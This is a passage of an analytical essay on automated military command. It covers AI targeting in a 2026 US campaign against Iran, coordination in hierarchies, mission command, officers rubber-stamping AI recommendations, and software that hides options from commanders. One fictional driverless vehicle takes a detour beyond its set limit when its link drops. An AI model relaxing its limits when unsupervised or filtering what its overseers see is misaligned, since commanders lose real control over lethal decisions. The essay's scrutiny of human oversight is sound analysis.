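This has not been confirmed. The New York Times reported, citing US officials, that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. According to O'Connor, other accounts blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. In early March, Manson found no indication of whether AI had played any part. The public therefore doesn't know whether Maven proposed the school as a target, whether a person chose it from an old list, or what checks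 anyone made before the launch.

If Maven did propose the target, it could have repeated an old mistake from one of its more than 150 sources, and the result may have looked more reliable than the original record. A human analyst using the same record could make the same mistake, but more slowly. Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI which copies existing methods can speed up this kind of error. He thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, whether a person or a machine made the decision.

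If the aim was to hit the base, there was little reason to hurry, because the buildings could not move and the United States had chosen the date of the attack. Taking an extra day to compare each building with recent images would have done little harm and would probably have revealed the wall, whatever part AI turns out to have played. Haste is easier to justify for a mobile launcher than for a building, so it makes sense to require a slower check for fixed targets even when software could approve them in seconds.

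### Two views of what the speed achieved

Supporters first cite the campaign's scale. Cooper called the opening attack nearly double the scale of the "shock and awe" bombing of Iraq in 2003. He later said US forces had met their military objectives in less than 40 days by reducing Iran's ability to threaten the region. Caine claimed on April 8 that US forces had destroyed 80 percent of Iran's air defense systems and attacked 90 percent of its weapons factories, according to AP's *US stats of Iran strikes included 950,000 gallons of coffee* (2026). Heinrichs of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, calculates in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* that Iran's missile and drone launch rate fell by about 90 percent in the first 100 hours.

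The most impressive figure concerns warnings to aircrews rather than strikes on targets. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, who heads Air Force Special Operations Command, said that AI had cut the time to get threat intelligence to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, by Air Force Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, cites his statement. An aircraft flying at 500 kilometers an hour covers between 170 and 250 kilometers in 20 to 30 minutes, so a warning could easily arrive after the crew had flown into danger. In three seconds the same aircraft covers about 400 meters. Skeptics should accept that speeding up this single stage brought a large gain, but the crew still decides how to respond to the warning.

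Feldstein objects that leaders confused speed and scale with victory. The software can produce a long list of targets but doesn't assess whether hitting them will win the war. Events since April mostly support him. Trump said in late March that 90 percent of Iran's missiles and launchers were gone, but by mid-May he had lowered the figure to 82 percent of its missiles, PBS reported in a review of his war aims. Cooper told lawmakers in May that Iran kept a "very moderate if not small" ability to strike. Turse (2026) argues in *A Point-by-Point Breakdown of Trump’s Failed Iran War Objectives* that by June the United States had achieved none of Trump's stated goals.

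Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. US forces could have sunk most of Iran's navy, as Caine claimed, without reopening the Strait of Hormuz, because Iran can still threaten tankers with mines and drones. Cooper's claim about military objectives and Turse's claim about the president's goals could both be largely true. If both are, the thousands of strikes are evidence about military output, not about the decisive advantage from speed that step 5 of the forcing argument requires.

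The skeptics' evidence is also limited, because a disappointing war does not show that faster targeting was useless. In a slower campaign, Iran's launches might have fallen less sharply in the first days, and more US crews might have died. Measuring Maven's contribution would require comparing the campaign with a similar one fought without it. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a poor substitute because the weapons and the enemy were different. With that caveat, cutting a task from one hour to three seconds makes it 1,200 times faster, while by Cooper's own comparison the attack was not quite twice the scale of the one in 2003.

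### A weaker enemy in the air

The United States had air supremacy over Iran and could strike "with relative impunity," according to an analysis in Just Security. Tankers, surveillance aircraft and drones could therefore operate under conditions that a war with China or Russia would probably not allow. This makes it hard for either side of the argument to apply the results to other wars.

Against a stronger enemy, physical limits might be even tighter. The United States would lose more aircraft, and it could not switch to short-range bombs until it had broken through the air defenses, so its cruise missiles would run out sooner. An enemy with better jamming and decoys could also spoil the data that Maven depends on. But more of the fighting would be urgent defense against missiles and aircraft, and more targets would appear for only a few minutes. Deciding could then take up a larger share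 of the time than it did in the war with Iran.

The war also gives little evidence about dispersed forces. Epic Fury used some one-way attack drones, but CENTCOM's equipment list consists mostly of the large platforms that a mosaic force would partly replace, including bombers, carriers and destroyers. A few hundred fighters returning to well-supplied bases have to adjust to one another much less than thousands of small units that constantly recombine. CENTCOM also says that people chose the targets for American strikes, so the campaign offers no comparison between automated command and a human commander with good software.

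## How hierarchy, doctrine and standard procedures reduce coordination

A force of thousands of small units would have more to coordinate than the few hundred fighters that flew over Iran. How much more depends on which units have to deal with each other. If each of n units had to coordinate directly with every other, then

number of links = n(n − 1) / 2

If each of 1,000 units coordinates directly with every other, the force needs 499,500 links. If the units instead report to leaders who have ten subordinates each, the force needs 100 junior leaders, ten senior leaders and one commander, but only 1,000 + 100 + 10 = 1,110 links. A force of 10,000 units would need almost 50 million links under the first arrangement and 11,110 under the second.

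Skeptics can use this arithmetic against steps 3 and 4 of the forcing argument. Armies already avoid having to make decisions about most possible combinations of units, because they have a hierarchy and procedures that settle common questions in advance. It is less clear that these methods would suit a force whose units constantly recombine.

### What the missing links cost

In this hierarchy, a unit's message passes through one junior leader to reach any of nine other units. It passes through three leaders to reach another 90 units, and through five, including the commander, to reach the remaining 900. If each leader takes two minutes to read the message and pass it on, five leaders delay it by ten minutes, even if the two units are on opposite sides of the same road. *Command and Control Theory*, a chapter of US Marine Corps doctrine, warns that each step also distorts information somewhat.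 Losing one senior leader cuts off 100 units until someone takes over.

Armies restore a few of the missing links. If the 1,000 units stood in a line and each could also call its neighbors, that would add 999 links, for a total of 2,109, still less than half a percent of 499,500. Some commanders also use what the Marine chapter calls a "directed telescope", a trusted officer or a sensor that reports straight to them on selected events.

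Overload at the top is a bigger danger. The number of requests that reach the commander is

requests per hour = units × requests per unit per hour × share that cross between senior leaders' groups

A hierarchy works only when units mostly need help from others in their own group. Suppose each of the 1,000 units needs something from another unit twice an hour. If that other unit is equally likely to be any of the 999, about 90 percent of the requests cross between groups and go through the commander. That is 1,800 an hour, more than anyone could handle. If only half a percent of requests cross between groups, the commander gets ten an hour.

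### Simon on nearly separable systems

*The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), by the American scholar of organizations Herbert Simon, describes the systems that meet this condition. Simon calls a system "nearly decomposable" when the interactions between its parts are weak but not negligible. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run depends only on their aggregate behavior.

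His example is a building with well-insulated walls between the rooms and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. After a few hours, all the cubicles in a room have nearly the same temperature, so one thermometer per room is enough. The rooms may still differ a lot from each other, and take several days to even out. A division commander similarly relies on one figure for a whole unit when a battalion reports that it has two days' fuel without listing the level in each tank.

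Simon also tells a parable about two watchmakers whose watches have 1,000 parts each. One watchmaker's unfinished watch falls apart whenever he stops to answer the phone. The other builds stable groups of ten parts, so he loses little work when he answers. If the chance of an interruption is 1 percent for each part added, Simon estimates that the first man takes about 4,000 times as long, though an exact calculation gives about 2,000. A military plan can have the same weakness. If it needs 1,000 units to arrive on time, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of being late, the plan will work about four times in 100,000. If it needs only ten, it will work about 90 percent of the time.

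Simon said his theory might be relevant to other systems, but that "application" would be too strong a word. *Simon on complexity* (2013), a post on the social science blog Understanding Society, judges his account significantly incomplete because he never absorbed the later theory of complex adaptive systems.

For armies, the more serious limit of Simon's theory is that somebody has to make the parts separable. A planner does this by giving each battalion its own area and mortars. A mosaic force would be less separable, because its advantage comes from letting any sensor work with any weapon, which raises the share of requests that cross between groups. Simon's theory supports hierarchy for nearly separable forces, but we can't conclude from it that a mosaic force would be nearly separable.

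### Getting by with less information

Van Creveld, in *Command in War* (1985), applies a similar idea to military history. An organization that lacks the information its task requires can either process more information or redesign itself and the task to need less. Van Creveld says these are the only possible responses, and that an organization that does neither will perform worse. In his view, the more successful armies mostly learned to need less information.

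Napoleon had no better means of communication than his opponents, who kept their forces close together to control them. He divided his army into parts that could operate alone for a limited time, and accepted more uncertainty in return. *The Case of the Prussian General Staff* describes each part as an independent "mini-army" with its own infantry, cavalry and artillery. In October 1806 Napoleon beat one Prussian force at Jena while Marshal Davout's corps, some hours' march away, beat a larger one at Auerstedt. Napoleon learned of the second battle only afterwards.

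In the 1970s the organization theorist Jay Galbraith divided the same choice into four options for companies. A company can reduce its need for information by keeping slack, such as spare time or stock, or by creating self-contained tasks, where each group has everything its job requires. It can also increase its capacity to process information through better information systems or through lateral ties between people at the same level.

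A general who holds a battalion in reserve has slack, so one late unit doesn't force an immediate change to everyone else's orders, but the reserve isn't fighting while it waits. A division with its own artillery is self-contained, but its guns may stand idle while the next division badly needs them.

The destroyer that Clark and colleagues want to replace is also self-contained. They may be right that it is too expensive and predictable, but dividing its functions among separate units creates new coordination work, which they propose to give to software. The need for machine help therefore comes partly from their design. A force with as many units but separate tasks could need much less.

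Some theorists would accept the extra coordination. David Alberts, one of the main writers on network-centric warfare, argues that forces should become less hierarchical because information technology lets them share information faster and more widely. Christopher Smith disputes this view of command in a study paper for the Australian Army.

### Decisions that procedures remove

Most armed forces also settle many questions before the fighting starts. The table gives the usual purpose of six procedures.

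| Procedure | What commanders settle beforehand | What a unit no longer has to do each time |
|---|---|---|
| Unit boundary | Which unit is responsible for each piece of ground | Ask its neighbors before moving or firing inside its own area |
| Fire support coordination line | Where the ground commander's control of individual attacks ends | Get the ground commander's clearance for each attack beyond the line |
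| Kill box | An area that aircraft, and sometimes artillery, may attack | Ask headquarters before each attack |
| Airspace control measure | Routes and altitudes for different kinds of aircraft | Work out a safe path around every other flight |
| Battle drill | A rehearsed response to a common event, such as an ambush | Plan the first moments of the response |
| Air tasking order | The missions, times and aircraft for a day's flights | Wait for a separate assignment |

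These methods seldom remove the need for coordination entirely. Aircrews attacking beyond a fire support coordination line still have to inform the commanders affected, if they can. An air tasking order normally takes about three days to prepare, so it can't include a target that appears on the day of the strikes. By Caine's count, almost a third of the targets in Operation Epic Fury emerged during the campaign, so planners have to keep some aircraft free as slack.

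Other procedures shorten the messages that remain. *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Multi-Service Brevity Codes* (2025), a manual from the Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA), gives the US services a shared list of code words. For example, a pilot with no munitions left can tell everyone on the frequency by saying "Winchester".

### Aircraft and artillery in the same kill box

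According to ALSSA, aircraft may attack ground targets in a blue kill box without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up. A purple kill box also lets artillery fire into the area. Pilots usually have to respect an altitude restriction, and gunners have to keep their shells below a set maximum height.

Suppose that aircraft must stay above 5,000 meters and shells below 4,000, which leaves a gap of 1,000 meters. These numbers are invented. The gunners can check the rule themselves. On level ground and without air resistance, a shell fired at an angle θ that lands a distance R away reaches a maximum height of

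h = R × tan θ / 4

A shell fired 15 kilometers at 45 degrees peaks at 3,750 meters, below the aircraft's airspace, so the crew may fire without calling anyone. Fired the same distance at 60 degrees, it would reach about 6,500 meters, well into that airspace, so the crew has to choose a flatter shot or ask for permission. Real crews use software or firing tables that account for air resistance, but they still don't have to know where any particular aircraft is.

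If crews carry out 12 air attacks and 40 artillery missions in an hour, clearing each one separately would take 52 clearances. With the purple box, headquarters makes one decision beforehand, and crews who follow the rule need no individual clearances. A faster computer at headquarters could issue the 52 clearances sooner, but the rule makes them unnecessary and would still work if the radios failed.

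The rule prevents pilots from flying lower for a better look and gunners from firing the steep shots they may need to reach behind a hill. The box keeps the two forces out of each other's way but doesn't help them work together. An aircraft and a battery can still attack the same truck. Somebody still has to send a message if the battery needs the aircraft to find a target, or if the aircraft needs the battery to suppress an air-defense gun before the aircraft attacks.

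Coordination procedures are very good at preventing interference, which probably accounts for much of the coordination load when thousands of drones share the same sky. But under the mosaic concept, units are supposed to combine in new ways, and a rule written beforehand can provide only the combinations that someone foresaw. This seems to be the main limit of procedures as a reply to the forcing argument.

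### Why divisional headquarters grew anyway

Procedures have not kept headquarters small. *The Twenty-First Century General* (King, 2018) summarizes the argument of King's later book *Command*, which compares how generals have led divisions since the First World War. A division of about 20,000 soldiers once held a front of no more than 3 kilometers, but by the end of the Cold War the front was about 15 kilometers. In Iraq in 2003, the enemy engaged the US 1st Marine Division along its 90-mile length as it advanced on Baghdad.

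King, a sociologist of the armed forces, describes this as a change from scale to scope. Twentieth-century divisions were large, but their operations were fairly simple. A modern commander has to combine ground combat with air power, cyber operations, information campaigns and coalition politics. King argues that no general can make all the decisions this requires alone, so commanders now share authority with deputies, subordinates and staff in what he calls "command collectives". He bases this on interviews with generals and observation inside divisional headquarters.

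King's account supports the skeptics in one respect, because armies responded to much greater complexity by reorganizing people and giving more of them authority. General Stanley McChrystal, whom King quotes, came to see his own approval of targets as a "rubber stamp that slowed the process". Freedman (2019) repeats the remark in *Command*, a review of King's book. The delay came from an unnecessary human approval, so letting a subordinate decide would have removed it without a machine.

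Still, King's evidence counts against the idea that armies can always get by with less information, because the reorganized headquarters processes more of it. Freedman reports that a US divisional headquarters can have as many as 400 people, ten times the number in the Second World War. That increase multiplies the possible one-to-one conversations by about 100, from 780 to 79,800. King admits that critics find the new system cumbersome and slow, but answers that it has proved itself in Iraq and Afghanistan and that there seems to be no other way to coordinate so many different activities. Supporters of automation would say that software now offers another way.

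Freedman doubts that the change is as deep as King claims, since generals have always told subordinates to give orders to others. He also asks whether King's comparison is fair, because a division in Bosnia in 1997 had a far more political role than one on the Somme in 1916. *Collective Command* (2021) argues that management writing on shared leadership and complexity has led King to misjudge how command has changed. The growth of the staff is harder to dispute than King's name for it. General Petraeus told King that there is one commander and everyone else is in support, which can be true even in a headquarters of 400.

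Black, Lucas and colleagues go further than King in *Command and Control in the Future* (2024), a study for the UK Ministry of Defence. They conclude that complex problems require armed forces to move away from hierarchy and step-by-step processes, though these may remain useful for simpler tasks. But they also find it hard to say definitively whether complexity is increasing or only taking different forms. This uncertainty weakens both their case against hierarchy and the forcing argument, because each assumes that coordination will become harder.

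### Missed chances and new enemies

A fixed boundary between groups can cause a force to miss a target. Suppose a drone sees a missile launcher just across the boundary, and the nearest armed unit belongs to the drone's own group. The group has to ask its neighbor before it fires. If the request takes ten minutes and the launcher leaves after five, the launcher escapes. Mosaic forces are meant to hit such targets.

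The services can also disagree about where a coordination line should lie. *Joint Fire Drill*, a 1998 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a dispute over who should control attacks deep in enemy territory. Planners had earlier assumed that the fire support coordination line would lie about 20 miles ahead of friendly ground troops. The Army, supported by the Navy and Marine Corps, wanted the ground or naval commander to have the main say throughout an assigned area that extended well past the line. Only the Air Force objected. If the ground commander controls a deeper zone, the troops are safer from stray bombs, but pilots have to coordinate more of their attacks. Faster coordination would reduce the burden on pilots, but commanders would still have to weigh it against the troops' safety.

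Software could also move the lines. A program might open a kill box for ten minutes around the launcher and close it when a friendly patrol approached. That would recover some of the lost opportunities, and it would be automated control because people would still decide the priorities and limits. But every change has to reach everyone it affects, and a gun crew that misses the message closing the box may fire on the patrol. A line that stays fixed for a day is cruder, but the crew is much more likely to know where it is.

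Procedures can fail altogether when the enemy does something new. An essay in The Strategy Bridge, an online military journal, explains this with a principle from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, that a control system needs at least as much variety as the disturbances it must control. For example, if an enemy has 20 tactics that each require a different response, a unit with only 12 drills has no rehearsed answer to at least eight of them. The essay expresses doubt that any control system can keep up with the variety of war, and recommends loosening control. A machine commander might have far more than 12 responses, but it would face the same requirement.

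The essay also cites Operation Anaconda, an American-led attack in Afghanistan in 2002. US forces concentrated all their available surveillance on a small, fixed area, but still underestimated the enemy's strength, misjudged the enemy's positions and failed to identify heavy artillery in plain sight. People observing the area directly found the mistakes, but the operation went ahead as planned. More computing power would not by itself have found the guns, but good planning software might have made it much easier to change the plan once the observers reported them. Coakley warns more generally in *Command and Control for War and Peace* that a detailed plan soon loses its value, and may do harm, unless someone adapts it to events.

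### The chocolate factory and the bundling of decisions

*Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*, an essay from the US Army War College, argues that keeping people in charge will fail in a different way. Hill and Gerras take the title from an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy*, in which two women wrap chocolates on an accelerating conveyor belt. When they fall behind, they eat some and hide others in their clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to go faster.

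Hill and Gerras expect officers who approve AI recommendations to behave much the same way. Sensors and autonomous weapons will require decisions faster than people can make them. An overloaded officer could ask for help, but the other officers will be overloaded too, and giving up goes against military culture. So officers will improvise. They may approve many recommendations at once, accept whatever the system proposes, or change its settings without permission, for example to let it handle more cases automatically. The armed forces would then have an illusion of human control. Hill and Gerras conclude that AI systems able to make lethal decisions without human intervention are probably inevitable.

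Suppose a system sends an officer 60 recommendations an hour, and each takes three minutes to check. The officer can check 20 an hour, so the backlog grows by 40 an hour and reaches 240 after six hours. Approving them in groups of three would prevent the backlog but leave only one minute to check each recommendation.

This is a strong objection because bundling can turn decision support into automated command without anyone intending it. If an officer approves a batch of 50 targets but looks closely at only two, the machine has in effect chosen the other 48. Hill and Gerras quote an intelligence officer who worked with Lavender, an AI system Israel reportedly used to select bombing targets in Gaza. He spent 20 seconds on each target and said he had "zero added value as a human". The players in the CSBA wargames also tended to accept the software's plans without much questioning, even though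 they were not under fire.

Skeptics could reply that hierarchy and doctrine bundle decisions too. A commander who sets up a purple kill box approves many future attacks. But the commander does so openly and beforehand, with time to think about the limits, and a crew still decides on each attack. An exhausted officer who clicks through 50 recommendations at 3 a.m. neither thinks through the limits beforehand nor properly considers each attack.

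The reply must also address who controls how fast targets arrive. Another Lavender user said 36,000 more targets were waiting. The software and the people who chose its settings produced that queue, and its length doesn't show that each target was urgent. A headquarters can raise the threshold for a recommendation, put three officers on the job in the example above, or let local units handle routine cases. It can't do this when the enemy sets the pace, as in a missile attack, and in that case Hill and Gerras are largely right.

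Elsewhere they conclude too quickly. They show that an overloaded approval system may give people little real control, but they don't compare removing the people with reducing the load. An exercise could test both by giving two staffs the same flood of recommendations. One staff would have more officers with authority to decide and a rule for holding back targets that could wait. The other would use a system that acted unless someone objected. Umpires could count the urgent targets each staff missed and the mistaken attacks it allowed.

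## Mission command as an alternative to central orchestration

Armies already spread decisions among more people through mission command, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and let them choose how. This is the skeptics' main answer to step 4 of the forcing argument, which holds that decisions will come faster than human commanders and staffs can make them. The U.S. Army comes close to accepting that step in *ADP 6-0* (2019), a manual on command and control, which states that no single person can keep up with all the decisions combat requires. The Army's solution is to divide those decisions among many people.

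### From Prussia to NATO

After Napoleon defeated Prussia in 1806, Prussian reformers concluded that the commander on the spot often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, trusted a plan only until the first encounter with the main enemy force, and he wanted orders to contain only the essentials. He warned that a general who kept intervening would take over his subordinates' tasks and multiply his own "to a point where he can no longer fulfill the whole of them." Supporters of automated command now predict the same overload, but Moltke's remedy was to delegate. The Germans called the method *Auftragstaktik*, or mission-type tactics, and wrote it into their regulations in 1888, after wars with Denmark, Austria and France.

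The US Army's field regulations of 1905 stated that an order "should not trespass on the province of the subordinate." NATO's *AJP-01* now lists mission command among the tenets of alliance doctrine, and the US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 1-1, Mission Command* describes it as a leadership philosophy built on decentralized execution. For some years the US Army also used the term for its command systems and for command and control as a whole. That confused people, so in 2019 the Army limited the term to the approach itself.

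### What the order contains

According to NATO's *AJP-3*, commanders who delegate should state their intentions and restrictions, name the objectives, and provide enough forces, resources and authority. They should also say which decisions they are keeping. Subordinates most need to know the reason for their objectives when the plan fails, because they can use it to decide which parts of the plan to give up.

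In a hypothetical example, a major commands three captains, each with four drone teams and two howitzer crews. The group is to cross a river by bridge at 2 a.m. so that it can attack the enemy's artillery when an infantry battalion advances at 6 a.m. At 1 a.m., a missile destroys the bridge.

Suppose first that brigade headquarters assigns every unit itself. It receives the news, asks all 18 units for their position and condition, and gets 18 replies. The staff picks a new crossing and a new place for each unit, sends 18 orders and receives 18 acknowledgements. Four units then find their route blocked. Each reports the problem, gets a new order and acknowledges it.

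Now suppose the major has an order by intent. Her aim is to silence the enemy's artillery from six to eight so that the battalion can advance without coming under shellfire. She may not fire into a nearby town, and headquarters keeps control of its two long-range missiles. She has the 18 units and 400 shells. She realizes that crossing the river was only a means to the aim. The howitzers can reach the enemy from the near bank, so she leaves them there and sends the drone teams to a ford downstream. The captains place their own units and deal with the four blocked routes. The major tells headquarters her new plan and reports again when the group is ready.

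| | Central assignment | Order by intent |
|---|---:|---:|
| Messages reaching headquarters | 45 | 2 |
| Messages sent by headquarters | 40 | 0 |
| Messages within the group | 0 | 55 |
| Decisions at headquarters | 23 | 0 |
| Decisions within the group | 0 | 23 |

Delegation leaves the same 23 decisions to make: one overall plan, 18 placements and four corrections. But if each takes two minutes, one officer at headquarters needs 46 minutes, while the major and her captains, working in parallel, need at most 22. They also exchange fewer messages, because the captains already know the condition of their units.

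Software could make all 23 decisions in a second, and if someone had entered the aim, it might also notice that the howitzers needn't cross. But it would still have to collect the status reports and deliver the orders, which is a serious weakness if the enemy is jamming the radios. Headquarters does have one advantage over the major, because it may know that a supply convoy is due to use the same ford at the same hour. The U.S. Army accordingly lists river crossings and air assaults among the operations that need tighter control, whereas a pursuit leaves much more room for initiative.

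### The advance on Baghdad

The best-known recent success that advocates cite is the US 3rd Infantry Division's advance on Baghdad in 2003. *The Myth of Mission Command*, a 2014 essay in The Strategy Bridge, draws on an interview with the division's commander, Major General Buford Blount. By its account, Blount stayed 24 hours ahead of what his superiors at V Corps and Central Command knew, and of the orders they sent. A central planner working from their information would have placed the division a day's advance behind its real position. David Perkins, who commanded one of its brigades, likewise credits the success of the "thunder runs" into Baghdad to clear intent from above and to superiors who accepted the risks their subordinates took.

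Both men were describing an operation in which they had held command, and the essay argues for mission command throughout. The Iraqi army was also too weak to exploit mistakes that a stronger enemy would have punished. The 24-hour delay was that of a 2003 headquarters, and a system that tracked every vehicle continuously might have kept up with Blount, at least while its links worked.

According to an essay in The Strategy Bridge, preparing an air tasking order took 24 hours during the Vietnam War but 72 to 96 hours in the Gulf War of 1991 and over Kosovo in 1999, although computers had improved enormously. The essay argues that better sensors give a headquarters more information than it can handle, so it slows its units to a pace it can coordinate. That is plausible, but the comparison doesn't separate the effect of central control from everything else that changed in air warfare over those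 30 years.

Quick decisions by the person on the spot help only if that person chooses well. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, point out that delegation has also produced disasters. In their reading, George Custer was exercising mission command when he attacked at the Little Bighorn in 1876, where he and all the men under his direct command died.

### Whether commanders really delegate

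Practice often falls short of the doctrine. In April 2019 General Stephen Townsend, then the head of Army training, said that many soldiers found the idea of mission command "confusing or insincere," according to the U.S. Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*. Some saw a large gap between what the doctrine promised and what happened. Senior leaders partly blamed mandatory training, which left junior leaders few chances to lead. After the manual's revision in July 2019, War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, reported that student research projects had identified garrison bureaucracy as another obstacle.

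An essay in The Strategy Bridge blames the personnel system for teaching officers to wait for orders and follow procedure. Officers change jobs before they have mastered them, and one visible failure can hurt a career. The essay adds that in Iraq and Afghanistan, several layers of command had to approve supporting fire.

This testimony from generals, students and advocates doesn't measure how often commanders overrule subordinates or how often they should have, but it does show that an army can't count on mission command just because its manuals require it. In June 2026 the Army closed its Mission Command Center of Excellence after 16 years. The U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Command inactivates Mission Command Center of Excellence* (2026) describes a reorganization that moved the center's staff and duties elsewhere, so the closure is weak evidence about the doctrine's future.

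### Training, networks and scarce missiles

Mission command takes a long time to build. The U.S. Army bases it on seven principles: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Several of these come only from training and serving together, and the Army concedes that there are few shortcuts to trust. This is a problem for skeptics, because a mosaic force constantly recombines its units. The major in the example might receive a drone team at midnight from a brigade she has never worked with. The Army answers that common doctrine and education give strangers a basic level of trust. That is probably enough for familiar tasks, but it seems a weak basis for letting a stranger abandon the plan.

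With better networks, a general who can watch a platoon on a screen will be tempted to direct it, and Hill and Niemi think the general may sometimes be right to do so. They distinguish awareness, which means knowing what is happening, from understanding, which means knowing why and what to do about it. Sensors and networks are making awareness easier to get at every level, but understanding remains rare, and the person who has it may be a staff officer far from the battle. Hill and Niemi would give each decision to whoever can make the best choice in time. High strategic risk and unusual complexity favor moving a decision up the hierarchy, while poor communications, a need for speed and many simultaneous operations favor moving it down.

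By these criteria, a widely dispersed force should mostly delegate, since it will have many operations under way and unreliable links. But Hill and Niemi expect automation to centralize control. If a group of robots coordinates itself at machine speed, a lieutenant can't improve on its choices in time, so people at higher levels will make the decisions that still matter. They compare this with early musketry, when massed fire worked only if the soldiers acted in unison. If they are right, mission command would weaken among junior officers, but command at the top would not be automated, because people there would still choose the aims, with fewer human subordinates to carry them out.

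Scarce weapons are the clearest limit to delegation. Suppose three groups each ask headquarters for a long-range missile, and headquarters has only two. All three may be following the commander's intent perfectly, but none can see how urgent the other requests are, so somebody above them has to choose. Under NATO doctrine, when commanders of equal rank can't agree about support, a common superior settles the matter, often by setting priorities.

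A staff can easily handle three requests for missiles, but a hundred groups might send a hundred an hour. Software could rank those requests and assign the missiles far faster than a staff. If a commander has set the priorities and approves the list, this is machine control under human command. It becomes automated command at a low level if the software also releases the missiles without a person deciding each case. Skeptics who rely on mission command have no good way to avoid central allocation here, and would do better to accept the software and argue about who sets the priorities.

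### Delegating to machines by intent

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) use the skeptics' argument to support machine autonomy. A commander could give a machine an aim and some limits, as he would a lieutenant, and let it act on its own within his intent. They think "meaningful human control," the usual standard in debates about autonomous weapons, requires a person to watch the machine and be able to step in. That gives up much of the machine's speed and depends on a link the enemy can attack.

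They illustrate the idea with a fictional story in which a driverless vehicle evacuates an unconscious soldier. The vehicle offers three routes, and the commander picks one that is partly concealed. The commander tells it to put concealment before speed, and to report back with a recommendation if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. The vehicle slows down to raise less dust, which adds 2 to 3 percent, so it only informs the commander. Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the only suitable detour adds 7 percent. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through, and it takes the detour anyway. The commander approves once the link returns, and the soldier reaches the hospital.

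Most of this is not automated command under the definitions used here, because a person set the aim, chose the route and fixed the limits, and the machine worked out the details. Hepworth and colleagues call it human command with AI-supported control. But they suggest that a machine could break its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. That would be automated command at a low level, so mission command could lead to automated command as well as being an alternative to it.

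Much depends on whether a machine can meet the doctrine's expectations of a subordinate. Hepworth and colleagues rate machines as suited to every principle they assess except mutual trust. They think a working model of the mission, and a commander with reason to rely on the machine, are enough for shared understanding. But they also report that researchers measure only how well people understand machines, and that nobody has yet measured or even defined the machine's understanding. In the story, the vehicle repeats its orders back to the commander, which is little evidence that it understands them. A better test would put it through hundreds of simulated missions in which the plan fails in unfamiliar ways, and compare its choices with those of experienced officers. Current AI models might do well on such a test, and a commander would then have more evidence about the machine than she has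 about most new lieutenants.

Initiative is harder to judge. On an hour-long journey, the difference between the 5 percent limit and the vehicle's 7 percent is 72 seconds. Nobody would punish a human driver for that, and *Auftragstaktik* expected officers to depart from earlier instructions when the situation demanded it. But the vehicle relaxed a limit because it had lost its link. If an armed machine followed the same rule, an enemy could widen the machine's authority by jamming its link. The designers would have to separate flexible limits, such as a time allowance, from absolute ones, such as a ban on firing into a town. People do this by judgment, and commanders rarely spell out which limits are which. The story can't show that a machine would tell them apart, because its ending is invented.

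According to the U.S. Army, commanders can delegate authority but remain responsible for what their subordinates do. The same would hold if they delegated to a machine, so Hepworth and colleagues are right that a chain of responsible people would still exist. But human subordinates also answer to their commander for how they use their authority. A captain who shells a town may have to explain herself, and she can lose her command or go to prison. Knowing this gives her a reason to refuse a bad order. Engineers can retrain or withdraw a faulty machine, but it isn't accountable for its choices, so the commander would be solely responsible for decisions she may not be able to reconstruct.

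The lack of mutual trust may matter less than it seems. Soldiers need to believe that their superiors will back them, or they will be afraid to take risks. A machine has no career to protect, so it doesn't need that reassurance. The commander does need well-founded confidence in the machine, and testing can provide some of it. Soldiers' confidence may also depend on who is in charge. Hepworth and colleagues cite research by Lushenko and Sparrow in which US military cadets were more willing to deploy with machines that people directed than under machines that directed people.

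### The triage trap

A commander with full authority can still choose only among the options she sees. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), an Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that software may increasingly determine what those options are. Talbert distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a person sees several possible targets but gives too much weight to the one the machine recommends. In the triage trap, the software has already filtered out the alternatives, so the commander can only approve or reject what is left. Mission command does not protect against this, because its rules establish who may decide but do not ensure that this person can see the options.

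Talbert's own example comes from a training exercise. An AI system was searching hotel camera feeds for a man playing an enemy of the team that ran the system. He left by a side exit with his head lowered and wearing a simple disguise, so the system gave that feed a low priority and promoted others. After another sensor suggested that he had gone, an analyst rewound the footage by hand and recognized him by his uneven walk. The software had worked as designed. This is one anecdote, which Talbert presents as an illustration, but it shows that carefully reviewing the feeds the system promoted would not have helped, because the right one was not among them.

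Suppose that software finds 200 possible targets and shows a commander ten. Even if she studies all ten closely, the software has filtered out the other 190 without her review. If it wrongly discarded ten of them, she will never know. But if an analyst checks 20 of the rejects at random, the chance of finding at least one of the ten mistakes is about 68 percent. Doing this regularly would take little work compared with reviewing everything.

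Human staffs filter options too. An officer who brings a general three plans has usually dropped several others, sometimes for bad reasons. But the general can ask what was left out, and another staff might have dropped different ones. Software can apply the same filter thousands of times a day without anyone asking what it left out. Talbert therefore wants doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, alternative targets or its own uncertainty. He would also have different people find a target and authorize the strike, hide the machine's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment, and require a one-sentence reason for each strike. He accepts that these steps take time and staff, and that some of them make no sense in missile defense, where there are only seconds to act.

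Relying on the same software can undo part of what an army gains by delegating. Three captains who look at a river for themselves may notice three different ways across. If all three use the same software, and it has ruled out the ford because of an old map, none of them will consider the ford, however much authority the major has given them.

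## Jamming and broken links between a central system and its forces

A captain who loses touch with headquarters can keep working toward her commander's aim. But if a central computer directs every unit, a unit that loses its link stops getting decisions. A dispersed force also depends on more links than a concentrated one, and an enemy can jam, intercept, locate or cut them. This vulnerability counts against step 6 of the forcing argument, at least when automated command means one machine at the center.

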